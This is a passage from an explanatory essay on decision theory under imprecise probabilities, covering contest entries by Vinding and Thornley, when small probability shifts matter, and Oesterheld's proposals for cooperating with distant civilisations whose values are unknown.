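Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that DiGiovanni's rule is too sensitive to outliers. If 99 reasonable sets of probabilities favour an action and one doesn't, the rule gives no verdict. He proposed that justification should come in degrees, so that a weak argument would provide a weak reason to act instead of none. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the example above, the project has a midpoint of about 0.3 and a half-width of about 4, while doing nothing is worth exactly zero. The result is about 0.08, where 1 would mean that the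 ranges no longer overlapped. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, replied that the edges of such ranges are too fuzzy for anyone to calculate a degree.

The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that people can rule out some options even when their probabilities are imprecise. Suppose option A gains 10 if a forecast is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, option B does the reverse, and option C always loses 2. If the probability that the forecast is right could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, neither A nor B is better than C across the whole range. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of zero at every probability, which is better than C's certain loss of 2. Thornley's method can rule out options like C, but it gives no reason to prefer A to B. Clifton thought that an option that is best on just one reasonable set of probabilities has very weak support.

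### When one percentage point matters

People willing to use single probabilities still need to know whether a small shift should change what they do. Suppose that project A does 100 units of good if a forecast is right and none if it is wrong, while project B does 50.5 units either way. If the forecast has a 50 per cent chance of being right, B is better by half a unit in expectation, and at 51 per cent A is better by the same amount. The one-point shift changes the decision, but switching to A gains only half a unit because the projects were already almost equally good.

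More generally, a one-point shift can improve the expected result of such a choice by at most 1 per cent of what is at stake, which is the total amount by which the comparison between the projects changes if the forecast is true rather than false. If $10,000 is at stake, the shift is worth at most $100, which wouldn't pay for much research. If $10 billion is at stake, it could be worth up to $100 million. Forecasts about space-faring civilisations might therefore matter, because such civilisations could contain enormous populations.

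When a probability is small, a shift of one percentage point can change a decision. A safeguard that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 is worth buying if the loss has more than a 1 per cent chance of happening. An argument that raised the chance from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent would therefore justify the purchase, but it would need a likelihood ratio of about 3. Few arguments about ems' values are likely to be that strong.

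High stakes also can't make up for not knowing whether an argument should raise or lower a probability. If its likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.2, it might move a probability of 50 per cent to anywhere between 47 and 55 per cent. Higher stakes increase the possible loss from following a misleading argument as much as the possible gain from following a good one.

### Acting without knowing what others value

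Oesterheld considers the objection that people should promote only their own values because they can never be certain enough how common other values are. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. Universal agreement on Earth might be a reason to expect the same values elsewhere, but people here disagree, and whatever someone values, other views are about as common. So this uncertainty gives nobody a special reason to favour their own values.

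His reply works against the claim that our values are probably the most common, but knowing them in detail is still a practical advantage. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one part could ruin a future designed around them. For example, a designer who understood everything about human values except our dislike of boredom might create a future that repeats one pleasant experience for ever. If alien values are equally fragile, a rough forecast of them would be of little use.

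Oesterheld thinks this exaggerates the problem, since endless repetition of a pleasant experience would still be better than a world full of suffering. He also points out that someone who wants to cooperate with distant civilisations doesn't have to satisfy any particular one. Acting on a poor guess about one civilisation's values will probably benefit another if their values are close together, but even a slightly wrong guess may benefit nobody if the values form small clusters with large gaps between them. He doesn't know which is true.

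He recommends some actions that require no forecast of what others value. People could research the subject, or make sure that better-informed successors, including advanced AI systems, are willing to cooperate with distant civilisations. These successors could then work out what to do. The plan depends on their learning much more than we can and still wanting to cooperate afterwards. Research also uses resources that could help people now, so it is a poor choice if the answers never become much clearer.

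Other actions rely on the little that people can already infer. Oesterheld suggests giving more weight to concerns that many civilisations might share, such as justice, welfare and freedom. Suppose that each of ten civilisations cares equally about welfare and about its own local tradition, and that one unit of resources would fully satisfy any one of these concerns. Spending the unit on welfare would give all ten civilisations half of what they want, while spending it on a tradition would do so for only one.

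The advantage is smaller if some civilisations care only about their traditions, because they would lose from any compromise that moved resources elsewhere. It is also smaller if some care about welfare only after they have protected their traditions. People also have to agree on what welfare is before they can promote it together. The method still requires a forecast of which values are widespread, but the forecast can be broad.

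Oesterheld adds that people with extreme values could move towards the middle. Utilitarians, for example, care only about welfare, while most potential cooperators probably care about other things too. He would therefore encourage utilitarians to give those things some weight, though he admits that nobody knows which things or how much.

Oesterheld also favours encouraging moral reflection, because he suspects that more civilisations want others to act on carefully considered values than on unconsidered ones. But people may support reflection mainly because they expect it to prove them right, and they can't all be right. Debate can also push opponents further apart. He leaves open whether more moral discussion on Earth would bring our values closer to those of distant civilisations.
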